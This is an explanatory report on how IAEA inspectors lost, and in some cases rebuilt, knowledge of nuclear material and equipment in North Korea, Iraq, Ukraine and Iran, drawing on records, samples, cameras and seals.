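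The IAEA drew no safeguards conclusion about North Korea for 2008, although its inspectors were at Yongbyon throughout the year. The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée (RPDC)* (2009) explains that the agency had not applied safeguards there since December 2002. The inspectors were monitoring a shut plant under a special arrangement, which did not count as applying safeguards.

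### 18,000 pages of records

On 8 May 2008 North Korea gave an American delegation the operating records of the reactor and the reprocessing plant. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the set ran to 18,822 pages and quoted the American envoy, Sung Kim, saying it "appears to be complete". The Arms Control Association's *NK Delivers Plutonium Documentation* lists daily logs, production notes and receipts going back to 1986. The records therefore covered the disputed shutdown of 1989 as well as the years after 2002.

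North Korea then made a formal declaration on 26 June. It said it had produced about 37 kg of plutonium, as Crail reported in *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling*. Most other figures at the time were higher.

| Source of the figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, November 2007 | 30 kg | Separated plutonium |
| North Korea, June 2008 | About 37 kg | Plutonium produced |
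| Hecker, February 2008 | 40–50 kg | Separated plutonium |
| US intelligence, August 2007 | Up to 50 kg | Plutonium produced before the 2006 test |
| Newer US estimates, reported in May 2008 | From 35–40 kg up to 50–60 kg | Plutonium stockpile |

North Korea's two figures may not conflict, since some of the plutonium it had produced was still in spent fuel. But the difference between 37 and 50 kg is enough for about three weapons, at 4 to 5 kg each.

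Operating records can narrow such a range, because they give the reactor's heat output. As a rule of thumb, a reactor of this type makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. Running at 20 megawatts for 300 days, it would make:

20 × 300 × 0.9 = 5,400 grams

A year of operation at 20 megawatts would have produced 5.4 kg of plutonium in the reactor, close to Hecker's figure of about 6 kg a year. If the operators had written down 16 megawatts instead, an estimate based on the logs would have been about 1 kg too low for each such year.

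Analysts can look for this kind of falsification by comparing the reactor's logs with its fuel deliveries and the reprocessing plant's receipts. Inventing daily entries for two plants over two decades without contradictions would be hard but, as Fetter had warned in 1993, not impossible. The records also cover only the plants that produced them. North Korea told the IAEA that it had run a pilot fuel plant from 1983 to 1986 and destroyed all the plant's operating records in 1991, shortly before the country's safeguards agreement took effect.

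Hecker thought inspectors could reach "a high degree of confidence" about the plutonium total, but only if they could also examine the waste and the equipment. The isotopes in the waste offer a check on the logs that does not rely on anybody's honesty, as does the reactor's graphite. Equipment matters because some plutonium always sticks in the pipes. If North Korea had said it lost a tenth of 40 kg this way, inspectors would have had to measure the residue to know whether the missing 4 kg was in the plant or in a weapon.

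### Uranium on the paper

In June 2008 the Washington Post reported that the United States had found fresh traces of highly enriched uranium on the documents themselves, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 23 June, 2008* (2008). Four months earlier, North Korean officials had told Hecker's group that the country had no uranium enrichment programme.

A trace like this is evidence that the paper, or somebody who handled it, had been in contact with highly enriched uranium or with something contaminated by it. It does not show who enriched the uranium or where. The particles could have come to North Korea on second-hand foreign equipment.

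The age of the particles could have helped settle this. Arms Control Wonk's *NORK HEU 3 1/2 Years Old?* (2009) describes a dispute among American intelligence agencies, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency held that one particle had been enriched in mid-2004. The particles came from the documents and from aluminium tubes that North Korea had let American experts examine. An enrichment date as recent as 2004 would make contamination from old equipment less likely.

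But dating a single particle is difficult. Analysts usually measure how much uranium-234 has decayed into thorium-230 since the material was last purified. Uranium-234 has a half-life of about 245,000 years, so in three and a half years only one atom in 100,000 decays. A particle contains so few of the resulting thorium atoms that a little contamination can change its apparent age by years.

### The dispute over samples

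In July 2008 the six governments agreed on an outline for checking North Korea's declaration: visits to the plants, a review of documents, interviews with technical staff, and any other measure that all six accepted. The United States wanted a detailed protocol before it would take North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

American negotiators went to Pyongyang at the start of October and afterward said they had reached an agreement. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-North Korea Understandings on Verification* (2008) lists "scientific procedures, including sampling and forensic activities" among the agreed measures, and says experts could visit undeclared sites only by mutual consent. On 13 November North Korea's foreign ministry denied having agreed to sampling. It said verification was limited to visits, documents and interviews, and would begin only after the promised fuel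 oil had arrived.

Both accounts could be accurate. The fact sheet says that a joint document and "certain other understandings" recorded the agreement, and American officials said that North Korea had accepted sampling orally. North Korea said that only the written text bound it. The Arms Control Association's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling* notes that American officials had not clearly separated the written terms from the unwritten ones when they presented the deal.

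North Korea also had a reasonable case about timing. The 2007 agreements did not require a verification protocol at that stage, and its partners were behind on oil deliveries, having supplied about 550,000 of the promised million tons by late November. A North Korean official suggested that the limits applied only "at the phase of disablement", which left open the possibility of sampling later.

The United States, Japan and South Korea wanted a written commitment at once, because without samples they would have to take much of the declaration on trust. In 1992, dust sampled from Yongbyon's glove boxes had contradicted North Korea's first declaration. That experience gave North Korea a reason to refuse sampling if it had something to hide. Refusing also gave it leverage in negotiations, and Gary Samore, a former White House official, predicted that it would allow samples "if the price is right".

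In December China drafted a compromise that mentioned "scientific verification procedures" and international standards but not samples. North Korea would not accept it, and the talks ended on 11 December without an agreement.

### Seals off, on and off again

While diplomats argued about the past, North Korea used the IAEA's access to the plants as leverage. On 24 September 2008 inspectors removed their seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant at North Korea's request, and North Korea barred them from the building. On 9 October it barred them from the other plants too. Two days later the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and on 13 October North Korea let the inspectors back in and allowed them to reinstall their equipment.

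The reprocessing plant had gone without seals or cameras for at least 19 days. In 2011 the IAEA nevertheless stated that no reprocessing had taken place there between July 2007 and April 2009.

The state of the reprocessing plant makes this conclusion credible. Since late 2007 North Korean workers, under American supervision, had been disabling the Yongbyon facilities to make them slower to restart. At the reprocessing plant they had cut steam lines and removed the crane motors and door mechanisms that brought spent fuel into the building. Hecker thought they would need months to undo this. North Korea would also have had to take spent fuel from the pond and reprocess it without inspectors noticing when they returned, and it had barred them from the reactor for only four days. In March 2009 the IAEA reported that all the rods unloaded so far were still under its seals and cameras.

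The last expulsion followed a rocket launch on 5 April 2009, which the UN Security Council condemned. On 14 April North Korea told the inspectors that it was ending all cooperation and would restart every plant. The next day the inspectors removed all the seals and switched off the cameras (IAEA, 2009), and on 16 April they left the country. Their evidence about the fuel ended as abruptly as it had in 2002, when North Korea cut the seals itself.

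On 25 April North Korea announced that it had begun reprocessing the rods, and it later said it had finished by the end of August. Ten days was a short time to undo months of disablement. North Korea had started reversing some of that work in August 2008, so parts of the plant may have been nearly ready, or the announcement may have been premature. The inspectors had measured the rods and knew roughly how much North Korea could extract from them, but they could not establish how much it did extract.

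### What outsiders have seen since

On 12 November 2010 North Korea showed Hecker and a few other visitors a hall full of centrifuges in one of the fuel factory's buildings. IAEA inspectors had access to the factory until 15 April 2009, and North Korean officials said construction began that month. The visitors reported about 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, groups of machines connected so that each stage enriches the uranium a little further. Their hosts gave the capacity as 8,000 separative work units a year, the standard measure of a plant's enrichment capacity.

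The officials said the hall made low enriched uranium for a power reactor. At that capacity, it could produce 1.5 to 1.9 tonnes of this fuel a year, depending on how much uranium-235 the operators left in the waste. If they rearranged the cascades, it could instead make roughly 33 kg of weapon-grade uranium, slightly more than one significant quantity. A visitor without instruments can't tell which material is in the pipes. The IAEA interviewed Hecker and found that the layout broadly matched a design sold by a smuggling network, but it could not confirm how the hall was configured or whether it was running.

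Satellite images have provided most of the evidence since then. Analysts used to watch the 5-megawatt reactor's cooling tower, but North Korea demolished it in 2008 and now cools the reactor with water that it discharges. The IAEA saw no sign of operation from December 2018 until July 2021, when it noticed discharges and inferred that the reactor had restarted, according to Janes' *North Korea appears to have restarted nuclear reactor at Yongbyon, says IAEA*. Analysts can infer from a discharge that the reactor is running, but they can't reliably infer its power. By the rule of thumb above, 300 days at 10 megawatts would yield 2.7 kg of plutonium, and 300 days at 20 megawatts would yield 5.4 kg.

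Steam at the reprocessing plant is similarly ambiguous. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) explains that operators need steam early in a campaign and again afterwards to treat the waste. The institute considered 4 to 6 kg of plutonium a reasonable estimate for a campaign in 2025. Nobody outside North Korea had measured the product, so the institute based its estimate on what such an old reactor was likely to have made.

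Test monitoring can establish that North Korea set off an explosion and roughly how powerful it was. American intelligence put the yield of the May 2009 test at a few kilotons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons* (2010). But yield depends on the design of the device as well as the amount of material inside, so yield alone does not show how much material was used. Each test also destroys material that inspectors might otherwise have weighed. The IAEA considered plutonium consistent with what it knew of the programme, but noted that it had no independent information on the material North Korea had used in either of its first two tests.

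The IAEA's latest report on North Korea, dated 28 August 2026, describes a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon. CSIS, a Washington research centre, had tracked the building in satellite images since construction began in December 2024, and the exterior was largely complete by June 2025. That month Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, noted that it resembled a known enrichment plant at Kangson. Photographs of the interior appeared only in June 2026, when North Korean state media covered a visit by the country's leader.

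The IAEA matched those photographs with satellite images to identify the building and estimate that it could hold up to 28 cascades, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*. The agency also reported that an expanded annex at Kangson had begun operating. According to Financial News (2026), the agency could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade contained, how well they performed or how much of the time they ran.

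These unknowns greatly affect any estimate of the stockpile. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) cites an estimate by VERTIC, a British verification organisation. VERTIC put North Korea's total capacity, including the new plant, at about 90,900 separative work units a year, enough for some 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium. If the centrifuges ran only half the time, they would make about 190 kg less, a difference of almost seven significant quantities a year at 90 per cent enrichment. It would be very hard to tell the two cases apart from a satellite image.

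### What a return would take

The IAEA has said for years that it is ready to go back. Its 2011 report repeated the offer, and the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026), delivered to the board in September, noted that the agency was still ready to engage.

Inspectors would first need a mandate. *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* (Carlson, 2020) discusses the agency's possible roles and mandates there. If governments repeated the 2007 arrangement, inspectors could seal the plants and stop the gap from growing, but they would again have no authority to measure the existing stock.

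For plutonium, the work would resemble what Hecker outlined in 2008, which covered reactor records, reprocessing records, waste, equipment and the plutonium itself. Today inspectors would also have to cover another 18 years of possible operation and account for the material used in nuclear tests. North Korea would have to grant access to its weapons, or to plutonium recovered from them, although in 2008 it would not declare the sites where it made the weapons.

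Highly enriched uranium would be harder to account for, because nobody has monitored its production at any stage. The bulkiest evidence would be the depleted uranium left as waste. A year's full production of 375 kg of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment would leave about 65 tonnes of waste, if the waste still contained 0.2 per cent uranium-235. Inspectors could weigh the waste, measure its enrichment and calculate how much highly enriched uranium had been produced. A 5 per cent error in the total would correspond to about 19 kg of weapon-grade uranium for each year of full production, so errors in the same direction over several years could hide enough for a weapon. The calculation would also fail if North Korea hid some of the waste.

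Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the staff, time or money that all this would take. Wolfsthal's estimate of months or years for the canned fuel covered only one store of items, which the IAEA had already counted. The €2.2 million budgeted for 2008 was for monitoring five shut plants and did not cover measuring any of the separated plutonium, so it is only a minimum cost.

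## Iraq and Ukraine: gaps that were largely closed

The IAEA has recovered from some gaps much better than from the one at Yongbyon. In Iraq, its most powerful inspections stopped for almost four years, but inspectors rebuilt most of their knowledge within four months of returning. In Ukraine, Russia's 2022 invasion cut data links from two nuclear sites, and the agency later recovered everything its instruments had recorded.

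### What inspectors knew about Iraq in 1998

Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme until the 1991 Gulf War while under ordinary safeguards. The UN Security Council then told the IAEA to find and dismantle the programme, and gave inspectors much wider powers than a safeguards agreement does. They could go anywhere immediately and without notice, take samples, and demand a report every six months on Iraq's nuclear-related activities, equipment and imports.

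By December 1998, inspectors had a baseline for Iraq's whole nuclear programme as well as its nuclear material. In a report to the Security Council, the IAEA (2003) recalled that it had removed all plutonium and highly enriched uranium from Iraq and destroyed or disabled the means of making more. It had found no sign that Iraq ever produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material itself. Inspectors had also tagged critical machine tools and knew most of the important staff by name. They still lacked documents on Iraq's progress with weapon design and centrifuges, and on the foreign help it had received. The IAEA had allowed for these open questions in its monitoring plan, so it could continue monitoring without settling them first.

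Inspectors left on 16 December 1998 because military action against Iraq was imminent.

### Yearly checks on sealed uranium

Iraq's ordinary safeguards agreement remained in force, so the IAEA could still check the uranium left in the country. Annan's *Letter dated 10 December 1999 from the Secretary-General* (2000) includes ElBaradei's explanation that inspectors had to verify the stock every calendar year, with no more than 14 months between checks. They had finished the last check on 14 October 1998, so the next was due by 14 December 1999. They carried it out in January 2000, a few weeks late, and returned in January 2001 and 2002.

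The uranium was stored at Location C, just outside the Tuwaitha nuclear complex near Baghdad. The IAEA (2003) reported a stock of 1.8 tonnes of low enriched uranium and 500 tonnes of natural uranium. The IAEA put the enrichment of the low enriched uranium at 2.6 per cent, so it contained about 47 kg of uranium-235, less than two-thirds of a significant quantity. The natural uranium came to about 50 significant quantities, at 10 tonnes each, but Iraq would have needed an enrichment plant to make weapon material from it.

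Seven experts carried out the 2002 check in five days. They verified only the sealed stock at Tuwaitha (IAEA, 2002), so they could not have detected a secret centrifuge workshop 50 km away. ElBaradei therefore repeated after each check that the IAEA could give no assurance that Iraq was complying with the Security Council's demands. In October 2001 he added that the longer the wider inspections were suspended, the harder it would be to rebuild what the agency had known in 1998.

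The IAEA kept studying satellite images during these years, but it received none of the half-yearly reports that Iraq owed. The record was practically unbroken for the stored uranium, but the gap for everything else in Iraq lasted three years and eleven months.

### Four months of inspections

Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002, after the Security Council gave Iraq a final chance to comply. By then Iraq had handed over its missing half-yearly reports. In December it added a long declaration, claiming mainly that its nuclear work since 1998 had been limited to permitted uses of radioisotopes, such as in medicine.

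In the first phase, which the IAEA called reconnaissance, inspectors returned to the important plants in the old programme, looked for the equipment they had monitored until 1998 and confirmed where key people now worked. Meanwhile, they began to investigate the four years since monitoring had stopped. They visited sites where satellite images showed new or altered buildings, including eight where other governments suspected nuclear activity.

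On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that the IAEA had made 218 inspections at 141 sites, including 21 it had never inspected before. The *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) gives the final count, on 17 March, as 237 inspections at about 148 locations. The teams averaged 14 people, inspected more than 1,600 buildings and rarely announced their visits.

In December inspectors took 91 samples of water, sediment and other material in a survey of Iraq's main waterways. The samples contained traces of radioisotopes from permitted medical use, which showed that the survey could detect fairly small releases. Inspectors also drove radiation detectors about 8,000 km around the country. Neither method would have revealed a centrifuge workshop that had not yet handled uranium, so the IAEA also needed evidence about people and purchases.

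Iraq supplied a list of 430 key technical staff from the old programme. Inspectors chose 17 people to interview at places the IAEA selected. The first refused to talk without an Iraqi official in the room, later ones agreed to come alone but insisted on taping the conversation, and two eventually spoke in private without a tape. The IAEA also learned that fewer than a third of the old centrifuge group still worked for its successor company. Customs investigators and computer specialists visited trading companies and factory purchasing departments and copied about 4,000 pages and 100 gigabytes of data, which the IAEA was still analysing when the inspections ended.

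| Question about the years 1998 to 2002 | What inspectors did | What the IAEA reported in March and April 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Did new or rebuilt buildings house nuclear work? | Visited those they had identified in satellite images | No sign of it |
| Where were the machine tools tagged before 1998? | Traced them | All critical ones found |
| Were the aluminium tubes Iraq tried to buy meant for centrifuges? | Studied design files, interviewed staff, examined samples | Unlikely; the evidence pointed to rockets |
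| Could Iraq's magnets serve in centrifuges? | Visited factories, reviewed drawings, analysed samples | None of the declared types could be used directly; enquiries abroad continued |
| Had Iraq agreed to buy uranium from Niger? | Compared the supposed contract papers with genuine letters from Niger's government | The papers were forged; other attempts could not be ruled out |

The aluminium tube investigation shows how inspectors can reconstruct events that nobody monitored. Iraq said it wanted the tubes for copies of an 81-millimetre rocket. Some governments doubted this because the specifications were so strict. IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* describes how inspectors traced those specifications through design documents, purchase records and committee minutes. Engineers had first set the tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and several committees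 had then changed them as the project faltered. Iraq could have forged some of this paperwork, but its account also had to match the interviews, the samples and what inspectors already knew from before 1998.

The inspectors had less success with HMX, a high explosive that can be used to set off a nuclear weapon. The IAEA had sealed 228 tonnes of it by 1998. Iraq declared that it had since moved 32 tonnes and blended them with sulphur to make industrial explosives, mostly for quarries that supplied cement plants. Inspectors verified and resealed the other 196 tonnes. They followed the records for the 32 tonnes and found traces of HMX at the sites where Iraq said it had stored the material. But they could not confirm how much Iraq had used in quarries, because HMX cannot be measured after it explodes. The IAEA could report only that it had no sign of any other use.

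### What the inspectors could not settle

ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March that three months of inspections had produced "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He presented this finding as provisional. In its April report, the IAEA estimated that, with continued Iraqi cooperation, it would have needed another two to three months to give credible assurance, and that some uncertainty would have remained even then.

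The inspectors did not get those months, because they left on 17 March after a warning of military action. An American-led coalition invaded three days later.

The findings had changed few minds among those who wanted the war. In *Iraq*, a briefing for the US Congress dated 13 March, Squassoni (2003) noted that many people expected little from the inspections because Iraq had so often thwarted earlier ones. On 16 March Dick Cheney, the US vice-president, said on NBC that he thought ElBaradei was wrong. Critics who thought Iraq probably had a hidden nuclear programme, and that inspectors would miss it, had little reason to change their minds when inspectors found no evidence of one. Their doubts had some basis, since Iraq had hidden a programme from the IAEA before 1991. The nuclear findings also could not settle the accusations about chemical and biological weapons, which a separate UN commission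 was investigating.

Governments with suspicions could have helped the IAEA test them. The agency had repeatedly asked for information it could act on, but reported that it received little until near the end.

A later investigation supported the agency's finding. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it.

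### The looting of Tuwaitha

Inspectors had last verified the uranium at Location C from 9 to 11 December 2002. They counted the containers, checked the tags, weighed and measured the material, and found no discrepancies. The site lacked proper protection during the invasion in late March and early April, and looters broke in. Reuters reported that nearby residents bought containers from the site for household use at about $2 each, and that American forces later bought them back for $3.

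The IAEA pressed for access, and the occupation authorities allowed a single inspection under Iraq's safeguards agreement. American officials stressed that the inspection set no precedent for a wider IAEA role (USINFO 2003). Seven inspectors worked at the store from 7 to 23 June.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the Safeguards Agreement between the Republic of Iraq* (2003) reports that somebody had removed seals from both buildings. In the first, many containers were missing, many others were empty, and uranium compounds covered a large part of the floor. In the second, one drum of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, was missing, but its contents seemed to be on the floor beside where it had stood. Two containers of waste had also been tipped out there.

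The inspectors collected and repacked the spilled material, keeping the compounds separate as far as possible so that they could compare each with the December inventory. Many of the missing containers also turned up. The team estimated that at least 10 kg of uranium compounds could have been dispersed. Its example was a few grams left in each of about 200 emptied containers, but that would total only about 1 kg, so the estimate must also allow for other losses.

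Ten kilograms is tiny compared with 500 tonnes. If it was natural uranium, it contained roughly 60 grams of uranium-235. But the IAEA gave the figure as a minimum, and inspectors could not have measured such a small loss precisely. If looters had spilled 10 tonnes, for instance, a weighing error of 0.1 per cent would equal 10 kg.

This recovery depended on a detailed inventory only six months old, and on looters who apparently wanted the drums more than the uranium. Thieves who knew what the material was worth would have taken the low enriched uranium, leaving none on the floor to recover.

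The equipment that inspectors had carefully traced fared worse. UN News' *UN watchdog concerned by disappearance of nuclear material from Iraq* (2004) reported that in October 2004 ElBaradei was still concerned about the "widespread and apparently systematic dismantlement" of sites the IAEA had previously monitored. The agency had checked the nuclear material again that August but had not resumed its wider inspections.

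### Lost links in Ukraine

When Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, Ukraine had 15 working power reactors at four plants and a large stock of old spent fuel at Chernobyl. The IAEA's cameras, seals and radiation monitors at these sites sent data to Vienna, so inspectors could visit less often.

Russian forces occupied Chernobyl on the first day of the invasion and the Zaporizhzhia plant in early March. Ukraine told the IAEA in special reports dated 25 February and 4 March that it had lost control of the nuclear material at both sites. A third report, in July, covered three smaller locations in the south-east.

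| Site | Link lost | Link restored | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | 27 February 2022 | Partly in late April, fully by 12 May | Recovered in full by early May |
| Zaporizhzhia | 30 May 2022 | 12 June | Stored at the plant and sent later |
| Zaporizhzhia | 25 June 2022 | 1 July | Recovered by September |

The Zaporizhzhia dates are from the IAEA, but Energoatom, the Ukrainian company that ran the plant, dated the first reconnection to 10 June. Interfax's *Zaporizhzhya NPP restores remote data transfer to IAEA after 10-day interruption* (2022) quotes Energoatom as saying that protected servers at the plant had kept all the data and sent them once the link returned. In its September summary, the IAEA (2022) blamed the interruptions on local telephone and mobile networks.

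The lost links only delayed the IAEA's access to the data because it remained stored on site. If a camera had stopped recording, repairing the link would not have recovered the missing images.

Stored data can still be lost if the memory fills up, the power fails or a shell hits the server. At Chernobyl, the data link had been down for 58 days when inspectors arrived on 26 April. A device with room for eight weeks of data would have filled up two days earlier. The site had also lost outside power from 9 to 14 March and relied on diesel generators. Even so, the IAEA recovered the data from every unattended monitor there, according to TASS's *IAEA says remote transfer of Chernobyl NPP monitoring data restored* (2022).

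The inspectors also verified the nuclear material at Chernobyl on 26 and 27 April, and the IAEA judged that this re-established continuity of knowledge. The verification met the three-month timeliness goal for plutonium in spent fuel. Technicians on the same visit installed a satellite link as a backup. By September they had not been able to install one at Zaporizhzhia.

### Checks that needed inspectors on site

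Even a perfect data link would not have been enough at Zaporizhzhia, because some checks have to be done in person. Inspectors have to see a refuelled reactor core before the operator closes the vessel, and the contents of a spent fuel cask before the cask leaves the area under surveillance. The seals on casks in the plant's dry store also can't be read remotely.

The operator refuelled two of the six reactors and then left them open until inspectors could come. This kept the fuel available for checking, whereas North Korea had unloaded its reactor in 1994 without waiting for them. By mid-July 2022, more than 14 months had passed since the last full inventory check at both reactors. Inspectors made the checks in early September and also verified the dry store and the fresh fuel store. The IAEA planned to consider the delay when drawing its annual conclusion about Ukraine.

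Elsewhere, safeguards work continued nearly as normal. In its report to the board that September, the IAEA (2022) counted 12 missions since the invasion, to 23 facilities and other locations, including checks of nine refuelled reactor cores. It had found nothing that raised a proliferation concern. In November, three inspectors reached a research institute in Kharkiv that shells had hit in March and June. They saw heavy damage but no indication of diversion, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA experts assess damage to Kharkiv nuclear research facility* (2022).

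Ukraine's operators helped a great deal by answering the IAEA's questions quickly and working remotely with its technicians to restore failed equipment. The regulator kept sending accounting reports on material at Zaporizhzhia after it lost control of the plant. But the recovery was not complete everywhere. Even before 2022, the IAEA had been unable to verify some material that Ukraine no longer controlled.

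### The position in 2026

Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) reported on 26 November that Russia still holds the Zaporizhzhia plant, which generates no power. Idle reactors produce no new plutonium, so inspectors have a fixed stock of fuel to check, which makes the accounting simpler. IAEA experts have been stationed at the plant since September 2022, and Kommersant's *На Запорожской АЭС прошла очередная ротация экспертов МАГАТЭ* (2026) reports that a new team took over in November.

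The IAEA team has limited access to the plant. The IAEA (2025) listed several places its team could not enter, including the western parts of all six turbine halls, and in February 2026 it noted that its staff had been kept out of the electrical switchyard for several years. Turbine halls and switchyards contain no nuclear fuel, so these restrictions mainly affect safety monitoring. But they also mean that the team's movements depend on the occupying forces. Official communication between the plant and Ukraine's regulator had not resumed in 2025, although Ukraine remains responsible for declaring the plant's material to the IAEA.

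The power supply is another weakness, because cameras and servers need electricity. In late November 2026, the Zaporizhzhia plant was running on emergency generators for the 28th time since the invasion, and the IAEA was trying to arrange a ninth local ceasefire so that engineers could repair the power line (World Nuclear News, *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs*, 2026).

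## Iran 2021 to 2025: recordings withheld and cameras removed

In Ukraine, the IAEA recovered its stored data once inspectors or a working link could reach the sites. Cameras at Iran's centrifuge workshops also kept recording after February 2021, but the government held the recordings and would release them only if the 2015 nuclear deal came back into force, which did not happen. Inspectors removed the cameras at Iran's demand in June 2022, and by 2025 the IAEA had concluded that it could never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

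### An agreement to keep recording

Under the 2015 deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal also let the IAEA monitor activities that an ordinary safeguards agreement doesn't cover. Inspectors could follow the manufacture of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it. They focused on rotors, the thin tubes that spin, and bellows, the flexible joints between sections of a rotor. They also measured Iran's output of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, and checked that all its uranium ore concentrate (yellowcake) went to a declared plant at Isfahan.

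The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran began dropping its own commitments a year later. *Iran, IAEA Reach Monitoring Agreement* (Davenport, 2021) describes an Iranian law of December 2020 that was meant to make the United States lift the sanctions faster. Following that law, Iran told the IAEA that it would end the deal's "voluntary transparency measures" on 23 February 2021. Iranian officials said they would reverse such steps if the United States lifted the sanctions.

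Iran had a reasonable legal case for most of this, because the extra monitoring came from the deal, and the IAEA itself distinguished it from the monitoring that Iran's safeguards agreement required. The exception on Iran's list was modified Code 3.1, a rule that a state must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) records the agency's reply that this was a legal obligation, which Iran could not suspend on its own.

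Two days before the deadline, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" for up to three months. The IAEA's equipment would keep running, and the data would stay in Iran under seal. Iran's atomic energy organisation said it would hand over the data if the sanctions ended within that time and erase them otherwise.

The arrangement deferred the loss of knowledge, because the IAEA could still learn what the cameras had recorded if it eventually got the recordings. Until then, it could not use them. In January 2022, for example, inspectors installed cameras in a new centrifuge workshop at Isfahan, but in April the IAEA reported that it could not confirm whether the workshop had begun production because it had no access to the recordings.

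Late access would also have limited what inspectors could do with the recordings. If a camera had filmed somebody loading undeclared rotors onto a truck in March 2021, inspectors who saw the footage two years later would have known that the rotors were missing, but too late to follow the truck.

In May 2021 the IAEA announced a one-month extension of the agreement. Four days later Iran wrote that it had not extended the agreement but would keep the data for up to another month. The IAEA reported in September that after 24 June it had only informal indications that its equipment was still working.

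Equipment that doesn't send data to Vienna needs servicing at least every three months. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, explain that inspectors have to replace the memory cards and batteries. The three-month limit passed around 24 August, but Iran didn't let inspectors service the equipment until 20 to 22 September. Only the recordings could show whether any camera had stopped in those four weeks.

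### The missing recording from Karaj

The largest gap in the recordings was at a workshop in Karaj, west of Tehran, that made rotors and bellows. The workshop was sabotaged on 23 June 2021. Iran blamed Israel, and satellite images showed parts of the roof missing, according to Bloomberg (2021).

Iran removed the IAEA's four cameras from the workshop after the attack. The agency asked to see them in July and again in August, but Iran did not show them to inspectors until 4 September. One camera was in pieces, another was severely damaged, and two looked intact. The inspectors put the storage media from three cameras under seal without examining them. The storage medium and recording unit of the wrecked camera were not among the pieces.

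Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site* reports that an unnamed Iranian official said the sabotage had also destroyed the storage device. When a journalist asked Grossi, the IAEA's director general, whether the device could have vanished in the attack, he replied, "We have doubts about that" (Khera (2021), in *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data*). An explosion could destroy a memory card, but it would usually leave some remains of the recording unit.

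Inspectors last had the chance to change storage media at other sites in late May. If they also did so at Karaj, the missing device may have held only about a month of pictures. The workshop then went without cameras for six months. In September the IAEA reported that Iran had let inspectors service equipment everywhere except Karaj, where it turned them away on 26 September. Under a deal the IAEA recorded on 15 December, Iran's security and judicial officials could first examine a sample camera, and inspectors would then install new ones before the end of the month.

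Grossi hoped that the new cameras would help the agency "put the story back together", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. But inspectors could not rule out that the workshop had made something in the meantime. A few weeks later Iran announced that it was moving production to Isfahan. Inspectors sealed the machines at Karaj and took down the cameras they had just installed. By April Iran had moved the sealed machines to Natanz, its main enrichment site, where it was opening another workshop.

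The loss at Karaj had already ruled out a complete record of rotor and bellows production since February 2021. The remaining recordings were still valuable, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (9 June 2022). If the deal came back into force, Iran would have to declare how many parts it had made, and inspectors could check whether that number was consistent with the recordings they had.

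### The removals of June 2022

Iran ended the arrangement on 8 June 2022, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution criticising Iran. The Arms Control Association called the move retaliation. Iran's foreign ministry described the resolution as "hasty and unbalanced" and blamed false information from Israel, while its atomic energy organisation said Iran was withdrawing voluntary measures that had been a sign of goodwill (Nuclear Engineering International).

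From 9 to 11 June inspectors removed 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow monitor at the heavy water plant at Khondab. They stored the equipment and recordings on site under IAEA seals. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reports that about 40 cameras stayed in place because the safeguards agreement required them. Iran had therefore ended the monitoring of things that are not nuclear material, or that come before the stage at which full safeguards apply, but unlike North Korea in 2002 it had not broken off inspections.

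Grossi said the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the old recordings if they were intact and the cameras were back within three to four weeks. After that, he warned, the state of the programme would be "anybody's guess" (The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*).

The cameras did not return, and the IAEA's assessments grew steadily more pessimistic. In September 2022, after 12 weeks without cameras, the IAEA expected "considerable challenges" in confirming Iran's inventory of centrifuges and heavy water, even if Iran cooperated fully. In November it added that any new baseline would take considerable time to establish and would be uncertain, and that the uncertainty was growing. By May 2025 the IAEA stated that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and inventory of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, and could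 not restore that knowledge.

### Why a count cannot replace the record

In February 2021 the IAEA had a good baseline for centrifuge parts. Cameras and seals covered every declared rotor and bellows, and inspectors could check the stock. To find out later whether any machines were missing, they would need the same subtraction that they use for nuclear material:

E = S + M − C − B

Here E is the number of centrifuges at unknown locations, S the number at the start, M the number made since then, C the number inspectors count at declared sites, and B the number that have broken. Inspectors knew S and could still count C. The recordings were their main evidence for M.

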